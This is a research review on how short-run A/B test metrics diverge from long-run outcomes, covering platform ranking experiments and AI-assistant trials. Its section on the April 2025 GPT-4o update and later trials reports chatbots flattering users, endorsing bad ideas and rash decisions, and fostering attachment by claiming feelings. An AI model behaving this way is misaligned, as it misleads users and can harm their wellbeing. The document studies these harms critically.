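| Facebook removes some quality terms from its ranking | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Activity lower after two years |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" videos | Watch time down 0.5% at three weeks | Recovered, then higher than in the holdout group, by three months |
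| Bing shows worse search results | More queries at once; slightly more visits for three days | Fewer visits from about two weeks on |
| Google shows fewer search ads | Revenue falls | Revenue level or higher |
| Pinterest adds badges | Daily active users up 7% | Still up, by 2.5% |

The effect of badges at Pinterest shrank over time but stayed positive, so a company that launched them based on the early result would have overestimated the gain but still made the right choice. In the other rows, the early result pointed to the wrong decision.

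### Clickbait and unwanted notifications

YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it had classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style, and compared viewers with a holdout group on the old ranking. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, described the test in a 2017 book on business goals but didn't say how large the eventual gain was.

Facebook ran the opposite experiment. Its feed ranking contains terms that push down low-quality posts, and it switched some of these terms off for a random group of users. Most of the effect came from two terms, one against clickbait and one against "ad farms", pages that exist mainly to show advertisements. The one-month figure comes from an internal document. The two-year result comes from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, and Cunningham and colleagues give no size for it. Facebook also kept changing its ranking during those two years, so the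 two-year result probably compares two feeds that had both changed since the experiment began.

The same mechanism probably explains both results. A sensational headline gets a click within seconds, but the disappointment afterwards makes the viewer slightly less likely to return, and the lost visits are spread over months. Both tests probably understate the benefit of demoting junk, because both groups of viewers draw on the same pool of posts and videos. If demotion discourages people from making junk, the comparison group also sees less of it, and the difference between the groups shrinks.

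Notifications follow a similar pattern. An irrelevant alert brings some people back at once, but it also makes people more likely to ignore or mute later ones. That would explain why sending fewer notifications reduced time spent on Facebook at first but increased it within a year.

Instagram's experience suggests that many notifications achieve little even in the short run. Its older system sent the notifications that people were most likely to click. Meta (2022) describes a replacement that estimates how much a notification changes a person's behaviour and sends it when that effect is large. Instagram then sent substantially fewer notifications, with no decline in engagement. Many of the clicks on the old notifications presumably came from people who would have opened the app anyway, the same confounding as in the free-time example.

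### Worse search results at Bing

A bug in an experiment once caused Bing, Microsoft's search engine, to show people very poor results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, report that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and the ads looked better next to bad results. Query share and revenue per search were two of Bing's top goals, so the bug looked like a success by those measures.

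Kohavi and colleagues explain the contradiction by splitting the number of queries into parts.

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a run of searches that ends after 30 minutes without activity. An A/B test can't measure the effect on users per month, because the company decides how many users enter each group. Queries per session should usually fall when a search engine improves, as long as people still finish their tasks. Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back. Bing made sessions per user the key part of its launch criterion.

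The bug was too brief to show the long-run damage, but Microsoft also degraded its search results on purpose. Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, gave half of 2.2 million users an older, weaker ranking algorithm for 47 days in early 2011. Queries per session rose by over 2% on the first day, a statistically significant increase. Sessions per user also rose for three days, then declined, and the decline took almost two weeks to become significant. Over the whole test, people with the worse results searched on 0.3% fewer days.

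The effects were much larger than that average among people who saw badly damaged results, but many people never saw one. Song and colleagues identified about 450 queries whose top three results had become much worse, then followed the roughly 5,000 people in each group who first made one of those queries after the third week. In the treatment group, these people's sessions fell by about 5% within days and by as much as 20% at the worst point. The number of queries they made rose for about a week while they tried to get what they wanted, then dropped below the control group's.

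The affected users didn't leave, however. The time between a person's first and last active day was about 11 days in both groups. But the share of navigational queries, in which people type the name of a site they already know, rose by about a quarter among the affected users, probably because they had stopped trusting Bing with anything harder. A retention measure that only recorded whether people were still active at the end of the test would have missed this change.

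The damage in the Bing test appeared as a disagreement between metrics, not as a reversal of any single metric. The early rise in sessions was never significant, and queries per session stayed higher in the treatment group for at least two weeks. A longer test would not have helped a team that counted queries per session, because that measure rises when people struggle to find what they want.

The harm can also continue after its cause is gone. In another Bing test, a bug gave users a very bad experience, and three months later they were still less active than before.

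### Advertising and slow learning

Showing more ads raises a search engine's revenue immediately, but the extra ads are weaker. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) studied how people respond over time to ads on Google search. People who see poor ads become less inclined to look at any ads, which the paper calls ads blindness, and good ads have the opposite effect. These changes depended on the relevance of the earlier ads and the quality of the pages they linked to. The paper's model predicts the long-term effect from measures available early. Google then gave ad quality more weight in its auction and halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

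How much money this made is less clear. Hohnhold and O'Brien say that reducing ads could have a neutral or even positive long-term effect on business. *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about their work, goes further and says that showing fewer ads earned Google less in the short run but more in the long run.

According to Sigerson and colleagues, Google found that effects in these experiments follow a simple exponential curve, steep at first and then flat. A small model based on that curve shows when a result changes sign. Suppose that cutting ads lowers revenue by 5% immediately, and that people gradually become more willing to click the remaining ads, which eventually adds 8%. If the learning takes about eight weeks to do most of its work, the effect in week t, in percent, is

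effect = −5 + 8 × (1 − e^(−t/8))

In an invented example, a company is losing 3.2% after two weeks, breaks even at about eight weeks, and is gaining 2.7% after six months. In general, the sign of the result changes only if the slow effect opposes the immediate one and is larger. If the slow effect works in the same direction, the result grows. If it opposes the immediate effect but is smaller, the result shrinks without crossing zero.

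### Effects that only changed size

Pinterest's badges, small marks that show something new is waiting, produced an immediate gain of 7%. In a test that ran for more than a year, the gain shrank to 2.5%, probably because people learned that a badge rarely meant much. Launching badges was still the right decision, but the smaller gain matters for decisions that depend on its size, such as how many engineers to assign to badges.

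Effects that grow over time seem to be at least as common. When YouTube made its home page recommendations more varied, more people watched at least one video a day, and this effect grew over four months. At Pandora, the radio service discussed earlier, the effects of changing the number of ads could be more than twice as large after a year as at two months, according to Sigerson and colleagues.

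Tests of chronological feeds also show effects that grow over time. In a 2018 Facebook test, people who got a partly chronological feed spent 3% less time on the site after ten days, and the gap was still widening when the test ended. In a similar three-month test in 2020, average time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed from 2016, and a 2022 paper found that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Ranking by predicted engagement therefore keeps use higher for years, and nothing in these tests suggests that this advantage eventually reverses.

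Some large early gains last. A new layout for ad titles on Bing raised revenue so fast that it set off an alarm designed to catch errors. Kohavi's later book *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, which has the same title as the 2012 paper, reports that the 12% gain was real and persisted when Microsoft repeated the test several times over a long period, without significant harm to the main measures of user experience. Revenue also jumped in the test with the search bug, so the size of an early gain doesn't show whether it will last, and the steady user-experience measures were a better sign.

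### How often the sign changes

Kohavi and colleagues searched Microsoft's tests for a significant effect that later became significant in the opposite direction and found none. Effects usually grew in their original direction. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the Netflix study described earlier, found no two-week winner that was significantly harmful over two months. Google told researchers that a short-run effect usually has the right direction, and most participants in the 2026 workshop agreed.

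Some apparent reversals are only noise. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that in a 21-day test of a change with no effect, the first day's estimate has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that will contain 95% of final estimates. The cumulative estimate then drifts back towards zero, which experimenters can mistake for a real trend. They show a test in which both groups received the same version, yet the estimated effect began below zero and climbed for four days, as if users were learning to like a new feature.

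These records are strong evidence about the first two months but much weaker evidence about the first two years. In the advertising example, the average effect would be a loss of 4.1% over the first 14 days and a loss of 1.8% over the first 63 days, the period Netflix used. Because both are losses, the short test would count as a success in a study that compares two weeks with two months. But a company relying on either result would reject a change that was worth a gain of nearly 3% after six months.

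Microsoft's standard of proof also makes reversals hard to find, because a reversal counts only if the short-run and long-run results are both statistically significant. Kohavi and colleagues show that running a test longer barely narrows the uncertainty on sessions per user, Bing's key measure of return visits. Longer tests include more users, but the differences between light and heavy users grow almost as fast as the number of users. A small harm that appears late could therefore easily go undetected on this measure.

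Workshop participants thought that published cases overstate how often effects change sign between the short run and the long run, because a reversal makes a better story than a test that behaved as expected. Long-running tests are also a selected sample, because teams usually stop tests with very large effects early.

That selection probably hides especially those cases in which early losses are later recovered, because a company sees the recovery only if it continues a test that is going badly. Kohavi and colleagues advise against extending a test that is significantly negative after a couple of weeks. This is sensible for most ideas, since only about a third of those tested at Microsoft improved their target metric. But a team that followed the advice might have stopped YouTube's demotion of junk videos at three weeks, and Facebook's filtering of notifications even sooner.

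Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time, so nobody can reliably say how often they reverse. Even a low rate would matter for large platforms, because a company that runs 10,000 tests a year and gets 1% of them backwards would have 100 wrong results.

According to workshop participants, reversals happen with changes to content quality or relevance, with aggressive charging in games (which raises revenue until players leave) and in some pricing tests. At Airbnb, short tests of pricing algorithms can give the wrong sign because of the delay between a booking and the stay. For instance, an algorithm that holds prices high until the date of the stay approaches could look bad in a two-week test because many of its bookings have yet to happen.

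Changes that each look good alone can also do harm together. Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?*, a page for its testing product, says the company's holdouts have revealed cases where individually positive changes had a negative combined effect over months. The page cites no study, and Spotify sells tools for running holdouts. But the claim is plausible, because ten features that each take a little more of a listener's attention can add up to an irritating app. A product can therefore get worse even if every change that tested well in the short run would also test well on its own in the long run.

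### Tweets that people engage with and tweets that they want

Nearly all the long-term results so far measure use or revenue, not whether users are better off. Asking people what they want to see is one way to narrow this gap.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated each tweet, in random order and without being told which set it came from, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

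People rated tweets from the engagement ranking 0.06 standard deviations higher than tweets from the chronological list, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The overall gain in stated preference is tiny compared with the effect on use in the long-running Twitter test, in which the chronological group saw 38% fewer posts.

It also changed how people felt. These are the effects of the engagement ranking relative to the chronological list, in standard deviations.

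| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Sadness the reader felt | +0.09 | – |
| Anxiety the reader felt | +0.12 | – |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 | – |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | – | −0.17 |

Readers felt more of every emotion, including happiness, so the ranking seems to select for intensity rather than for misery.

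Milli and colleagues built a third list from the tweets each person said they wanted. It contained less anger, less partisanship and fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many attacks on the other side as before. Giving people what they ask for may therefore satisfy them and still leave them with a one-sided feed. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, the list became much less hostile without adding more content from the reader's own side.

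The study measured users' feelings at only one point in time, so it can't show whether those feelings lasted. Its participants were younger than American Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The chronological list is an imperfect neutral baseline because the ranking had influenced whom people followed over the years.

### Experiments that measured well-being

It is hard for platforms to raise general well-being. Hiding the number of likes on Instagram, for example, reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and had no measurable effect on general well-being. Facebook's 2018 shift towards "meaningful social interaction" raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%, and Facebook's later measurements of satisfaction with the feed showed changes that were barely significant or not significant.

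The 2020 test of chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram is the best-known external check. People spent 10% to 20% less time on the platforms, but Milli and colleagues note that the researchers found no significant effect on hostility between political camps. The chronological feed also raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources, by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The null result means that one imperfect feed was about as good as another on the outcomes measured, so feeds could still make a difference.

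A more targeted change did have an effect. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them up or down. People who saw fewer of these posts became warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more became colder, by more than two points on a 100-point scale in each case. This result concerns political feeling after ten days, not well-being over a year.

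Deactivation trials measure what happens when people stop using a platform altogether. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The people who deactivated scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being than those who kept their accounts. They also spent more time with friends and family, knew less about the news, and continued to use Facebook less after the trial ended.

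Two larger trials followed before the 2020 election. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott and colleagues report that six weeks without Facebook improved a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, compared with people who left for one week. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations. An improvement of 0.06 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

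These effects are real but small, and they may be slightly inflated, because participants knew they had given up a platform and might have expected to feel better. Their small size also helps explain why ranking tests show so little effect on well-being. If removing a whole platform changes well-being by about 0.06, modestly reordering its posts will usually change it by less, and even a large A/B test may fail to detect the difference.

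### What retention can say about welfare

Long-run retention is a better guide to what people want than early clicks are. In the YouTube, Facebook and Bing cases, a loss of quality that clicks or queries had hidden became apparent over time because people could judge the product and switch to alternatives. According to Cunningham and colleagues, several platforms have found that predicted answers to survey questions about individual posts correlate with long-term retention, though the researchers know of no clear public evidence of this. The correlation suggests that what people say they value overlaps with what brings them back.

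The deactivation trials show how that inference can fail. The participants were regular users, so any retention metric would have counted them as successes, but on average they felt slightly better without the product. Habit is one reason. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) estimated in *Digital Addiction*, from an experiment with phone users, that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. Use can also shape preferences. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that when people repeatedly choose the same content, the choice may partly reflect what the platform showed them earlier.

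A rise in average retention could also hide different effects on different users. Li, Jiang and Liu cite a study of adolescents in which more social media use went with better mood for some, worse mood for others, and little change for the rest.

Companies with long holdouts could measure user welfare directly. Facebook has kept a small random group of users free of ads to measure the combined effect of its advertising. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, by Collis and co-authors, uses that group as a nine-year experiment. The researchers offered users money to give up Facebook for a month and compared how much they asked for. The typical amount was about $32, with no significant difference between users who saw ads and users who didn't, and the results ruled out a gap larger than about 10% of that amount. The comparison covers only people who were still using Facebook, so it would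 miss anyone the ads had already driven away.

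## AI assistants: ratings, return visits and finished tasks against later outcomes

Later outcomes took weeks or months to appear in most of the recommender cases, but in the best-known case involving an AI assistant, the problem was obvious within a weekend.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It praised bad ideas, agreed with people's fears and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI traced the problem partly to the model's training, which uses reward signals, or scores that teach the model which kinds of answers to give more often. For this update the company had made several changes, including adding a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but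 OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before launch mostly favored the update. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who try each model by hand said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. The launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had built one in 2022. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' misgivings. By Sunday it was changing the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

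Users had also returned more often to the flattering version. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that engineers had built many candidate versions and tested the best few on users. People preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH went too far in prolonging conversations and praising people. At Bing, return visits had eventually revealed poor search results that query counts did not show, but here they agreed with the ratings.

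In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That diagnosis may be right, but the episode is weak evidence for it, because HH was the default for only a few days and nobody measured its long-term outcomes. The objection that proved correct also came before the launch, from people who had talked to the model. A longer A/B test with the same metrics might have favored HH even more strongly, because none of those metrics measured flattery.

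Later events suggest that a warmer chatbot can keep drawing more return visits for months. The version that OpenAI restored itself came from an update that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called too sycophantic. GPT-4o remained the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which validated people less. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Competition was also growing, so these events don't show how much the chatbot's tone alone affected use.

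Averages can also hide severe harm to a few people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though this doesn't show that the chatbot caused the symptoms. At that rate, a test group of 10,000 people would include about seven such users, and if all seven came back every day, they would count in the new version's favor.

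OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over behaviour problems based on proxy measurements or testers' judgments, even when the A/B test looks good. It has also said it may add an opt-in trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback.

### Three weeks of flattery

A three-week trial provides some of the evidence missing from the GPT-4o episode. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. All three chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o with different instructions. People in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal decisions. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

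People rated conversations with the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful than those with the other two. They also felt better afterwards, felt more understood and were more willing to act on the advice. The sycophantic version would have won a short A/B test on any of these measures. But its users were less satisfied with their real-world social contact than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). They also came closer to preferring the chatbot to friends and family for personal advice.

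The drop in social satisfaction was small and should be interpreted cautiously, because Ibrahim and colleagues had preregistered social satisfaction only as an exploratory measure. Three of their four primary outcomes, including intellectual humility and how well people felt others understood them, showed no significant difference from the neutral group. People with the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with others as before, and their emotional well-being was no different. The trial shows that people can rate a version as more helpful and still end up slightly worse off on one later outcome. It doesn't show that flattery did broad harm within three weeks, and it was too short to show whether the effect would grow or fade over a year.

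Asking users to choose for themselves doesn't seem like it would solve the problem. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to all three chatbots without labels and then pick the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic one was picked by 54.6%, compared with the third it would have received in an even split. They chose it because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood, and they were no more likely than people who picked another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. OpenAI consults side-by-side choices of this kind, among other measures, before a launch.

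### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a longer trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the internal activations of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make it more or less relationship-seeking. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and shared personal details, while the coldest were formal and distant.

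After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was four points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the cold ones had risen by 0.19. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the ratings would have met at about the thirty-second session. A developer using the first rating as an autosurrogate would have had to multiply the initial gap by about 0.4 to predict the gap a month later.

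People felt about 2.5 points better after talking to the warm versions than to the cold ones, but this benefit also shrank over the month. By the end, the estimated difference in emotional health between the two groups, on a combination of standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety and well-being, was 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). The interval rules out a benefit as large as the 0.06 that people gained from six weeks without Facebook. A non-randomized comparison with people who had talked to the chatbot only once suggests that discussing emotional topics all month had no effect on emotional health either.

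Other measures moved the opposite way from the engagement ratings. The warm versions left people sadder when conversations ended and more eager to seek AI companionship in future, even as their enjoyment fell. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more over the month while liking it less. They calculated that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. If the same happens in ordinary use, some people will return to a chatbot more often while getting less from it, and a company that measures success by return visits would count that as an improvement.

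Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate level of warmth. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was already slightly on the warm side of their scale.

### What heavy use goes with

Several observational studies have followed ordinary users, and their results disagree. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters and companions, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the app more intensively at the start were much more likely to still be using it. But sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being, mostly because heavier users spent less time with other people in person.

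Zhang and colleagues adjusted for people's well-being at the start, which helps. But the survey measured continued use, time with others and final well-being at the same time, so some people might have withdrawn from friends and turned to the chatbot because their lives got harder during the year. Nearly two-thirds of the original sample also didn't answer the second survey. The month-long study of 981 people that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has a similar weakness, because people decided for themselves how much to use ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

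On Ash, the mental-health chatbot described earlier, the correlation goes the other way. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, followed 1,284 new users for four weeks. Life satisfaction, satisfaction with relationships, sleep and the number of days people left home all improved. People who used the app on more days improved more, but the number of messages they sent, perhaps the easiest engagement metric for a chatbot to log, did not predict improvement on any of the four measures.

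The study had no control group and included only people who were still answering surveys in the fourth week. Two of its authors work for the company that makes Ash. New users of a mental-health app often arrive at a low point, so some would have improved anyway. Recovery may also have led to regular use instead of resulting from it.

Even if the correlation between active days and life satisfaction were entirely causal, it would be of little use for choosing between versions. Each extra active day was associated with 0.027 more points of life satisfaction on an 11-point scale, or about 0.01 standard deviations. If a new prompt got people to open the app on one more day in the month, confirming a benefit of that size would take about 157,000 survey answers in each group, by the calculation given earlier.

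Regular use therefore correlates with better outcomes on one product and worse outcomes on another. Both correlations could be partly causal, since an app that coaches people towards their goals may well affect them differently from one that offers fictional company. If so, an index learned on one product would get the sign of the effect wrong on the other.

### Finished tasks and unaided skill

Finished tasks can be checked, which makes them seem firmer evidence than ratings, but the score measures what the person and the assistant did together. For a student or trainee, the later outcome is what the person can do alone.

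*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. During math practice, some classes used GPT Base, an interface much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which teachers had helped to design and which gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only textbooks and notes. Practice scores were 48% higher than the control group's with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. On a later exam, which all the students took without help, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the control group. The researchers concluded that students had used GPT Base as a crutch.

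The 17% loss is less certain than its many citations suggest. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, reran the analysis from the published data. The trial assigned whole classrooms to groups. The main analysis covers 44 classrooms, and six of the 13 GPT Base classrooms had teachers with no class in another group. Methods designed for so few classrooms give the following effects relative to the control group, on a scale where 1 is full marks.

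| | Practice with AI | Exam without AI | 95% interval for the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | +0.137 | −0.054 | −0.124 to 0.015 |
| GPT Tutor | +0.361 | −0.004 | −0.042 to 0.033 |

The practice gains are unlikely to be chance, but the exam loss could be (p = 0.11). The result for GPT Tutor is more informative about surrogates, because even the top of the confidence interval for its exam gain, 0.033, is only 9% of its practice gain. A developer who judged the tutor by students' practice scores would have expected a large improvement in mathematics, little or none of which carried over to the exam.

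The exam also came minutes after the practice, so it measures unaided skill but not long-term outcomes, such as the effect of using the tool for a school year.

Other experiments over similarly short periods had similar results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports a series of randomized trials with 1,222 people, on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI help, but once they lost it, they did worse and gave up more easily than people who had never had it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Shen and Tamkin in which developers with access to AI ended up with less mastery of an unfamiliar code library.

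A coding experiment with 55 participants suggests one reason. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), the group with AI scored 0.89 on the assignment and the group without it scored 0.69. But the unaided group did better on a quiz about the material, both immediately and later. Right after the session, 85% of the unaided group could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of the AI group. The unaided group also spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, 11.4 minutes against 5.9. The AI group may have learned less partly because it spent less time learning, which a developer with a deadline might accept as a fair trade.

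Remembering a line of code is also quite different from maintaining a program, so a company that cares about maintenance would need to track the code itself, as Cursor does with its Keep Rate.

Anyone does worse without a useful tool, and Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that a drop in performance after losing one doesn't show that it damaged the person's ability. The trials deal with this by testing the control group without AI as well, so any difference between the groups comes from what people learned. Whether unaided skill is the right outcome to measure depends on the person. It probably is for a student facing an exam or a developer who has to check the assistant's code, but it matters less for someone who only wants a letter translated.

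Comparisons are much less reliable when people choose for themselves whether to use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute on their own, while those who hadn't solved 3.86. The people who asked may have been weaker solvers from the start, so initial skill could confound this comparison, as free time could in the earlier one. The study therefore models each person's initial ability separately.

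### Gains that lasted

Some trials have found that AI help improves what people can do without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A random half could use ChatGPT. That group scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 standard deviations) on a test without AI immediately afterwards. A week later it was 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations), though this smaller gain could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

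Graders rated the essays that students wrote with access to ChatGPT 0.34 standard deviations higher than the control group's. A week later both groups wrote a new essay on the same topic without AI, and the ChatGPT group still scored 0.24 standard deviations higher (p = 0.083). In this trial, ratings of the finished essays overstated the later gain in skill but had the right sign.

The design of Contractor and Reyes's trial probably explains part of the difference from the coding study. Both groups spent about the same time studying, so AI could not harm their learning by shortening it. Students with ChatGPT spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. In ordinary use, people can stop as soon as the work is done. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), an observational study of millions of interactions on a math platform, found that generative AI reduced both study time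 and how much students learned.

How people use the assistant may also matter. Contractor and Reyes read the ChatGPT logs and found that students who mostly asked for explanations kept their advantage, while those who had it write the essay for them did not. But students chose how to use it, and only 9% of the AI users, about half a dozen people, had it write the essay. In the randomized comparison of GPT Tutor and GPT Base in Turkey, exam scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.14). The popular view that AI tutoring helps and AI answers harm is plausible, but there is still little direct evidence for it.

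Experience may change the effect too. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial in which an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Average accuracy can also hide a change in the kind of mistakes people make. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe medical trainees who worked with a biased AI and kept repeating its bias when they later worked without it. The trainees were, however, slightly more accurate on cases where the AI had been right.

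In the largest of these trials, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) followed 7,200 students over three semesters. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, such as coaches that ask questions, practice problems and simulated clients. The researchers randomly assigned classes to get their tools immediately or a term later. Scores on supervised exams without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59), a gain that the usual early measures would have missed.

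Engagement and satisfaction didn't change detectably. Engagement was measured by whatever each class recorded, such as attendance, finished homework or time on the course website. The estimated effect was −0.07 standard deviations on engagement and −0.11 on course evaluations. An education company might have dropped the tools if it had tested them on these measures. The intervals are wide, so the tools could have raised engagement a little, but neither measure indicated an exam gain of that size. Similarly, in Contractor and Reyes's trial, access to ChatGPT raised test scores but left students' self-rated knowledge unchanged.

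Among students in the AI classes, 16 times as many said the tools had improved the course as said they had worsened it. That fits the exam result, but the adults who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were also pleased with it.

AI raised learning by an average of 0.19 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29) across the 14 other experiments that Contractor and Reyes collected. The reports of harm are therefore not typical of the trials so far, but many of those trials tested tools adapted for teaching rather than the chatbots most students use.

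According to Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, Corbett and Tangen had 375 people talk to an AI that corrected a mistaken belief about psychology, read a textbook passage on the subject, or have a neutral conversation with an AI. Right afterwards, belief in the error was 37 points lower on a 100-point scale in the group the AI corrected than in the neutral group. The difference was 30 points after ten days and 21 after two months. More than half of the shrinkage came from the neutral group, whose belief fell without any correction, perhaps because the researchers had picked each person's strongest error and extreme answers tend to drift back. The AI's advantage over the textbook shrank only from ten points to eight, so how fast an effect appears to fade can depend on what the control group received.

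### Which pairs have randomized evidence

These trials give seven pairs of an early measure and a later outcome in which random assignment stands behind both effects.

| Early measure | Later outcome | Gap | Early effect | Later effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated helpfulness of a chat | Satisfaction with social contact | Up to 3 weeks | Higher | Lower by 0.19 on a 7-point scale | Ibrahim and colleagues |
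| How engaging the first chat was | The same rating after 20 chats | 4 weeks | +11 points | +4 points | Kirk and colleagues |
| Mood after a chat | Emotional health | 4 weeks | +2.5 points | None detected | Kirk and colleagues |
| Practice score with an AI tutor | Exam without AI | Minutes | +0.36 | None detected | Bastani and colleagues |
| Essay written with AI | Essay without AI | 1 week | +0.34 SD | +0.24 SD | Contractor and Reyes |
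| Course engagement and ratings | Supervised exam | Within a term | None detected | +0.32 SD | Li and colleagues |
| Belief right after a correction | The same belief | 2 months | −37 points | −21 points | Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues |

Early effects had the right sign but were too large when the same measure was repeated later, and they were poor predictors when the later outcome measured something different. A single conversion factor from finished tasks to skill does not seem possible for now, since the later effect was 70% of the early one for the essays and roughly zero for GPT Tutor.

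Each row also comes from one trial, so it gives only one point on the kind of line a company would fit to its past A/B tests.

The table is missing the pairs that matter most to developers. It has nothing on thumbs-up ratings or on how return visits relate to a user's welfare. Meta's evaluator for its assistant stops at seven-day engagement. In the month-long chatbot trial the researchers set the schedule, and in the three-week trial they paid a bonus for finishing every session, so neither trial could show whether people would have come back on their own. OpenAI's test of HH measured whether people came back, but not how they fared afterwards. A trial could measure both by letting people come and go freely and then surveying everyone, including those who had stopped.

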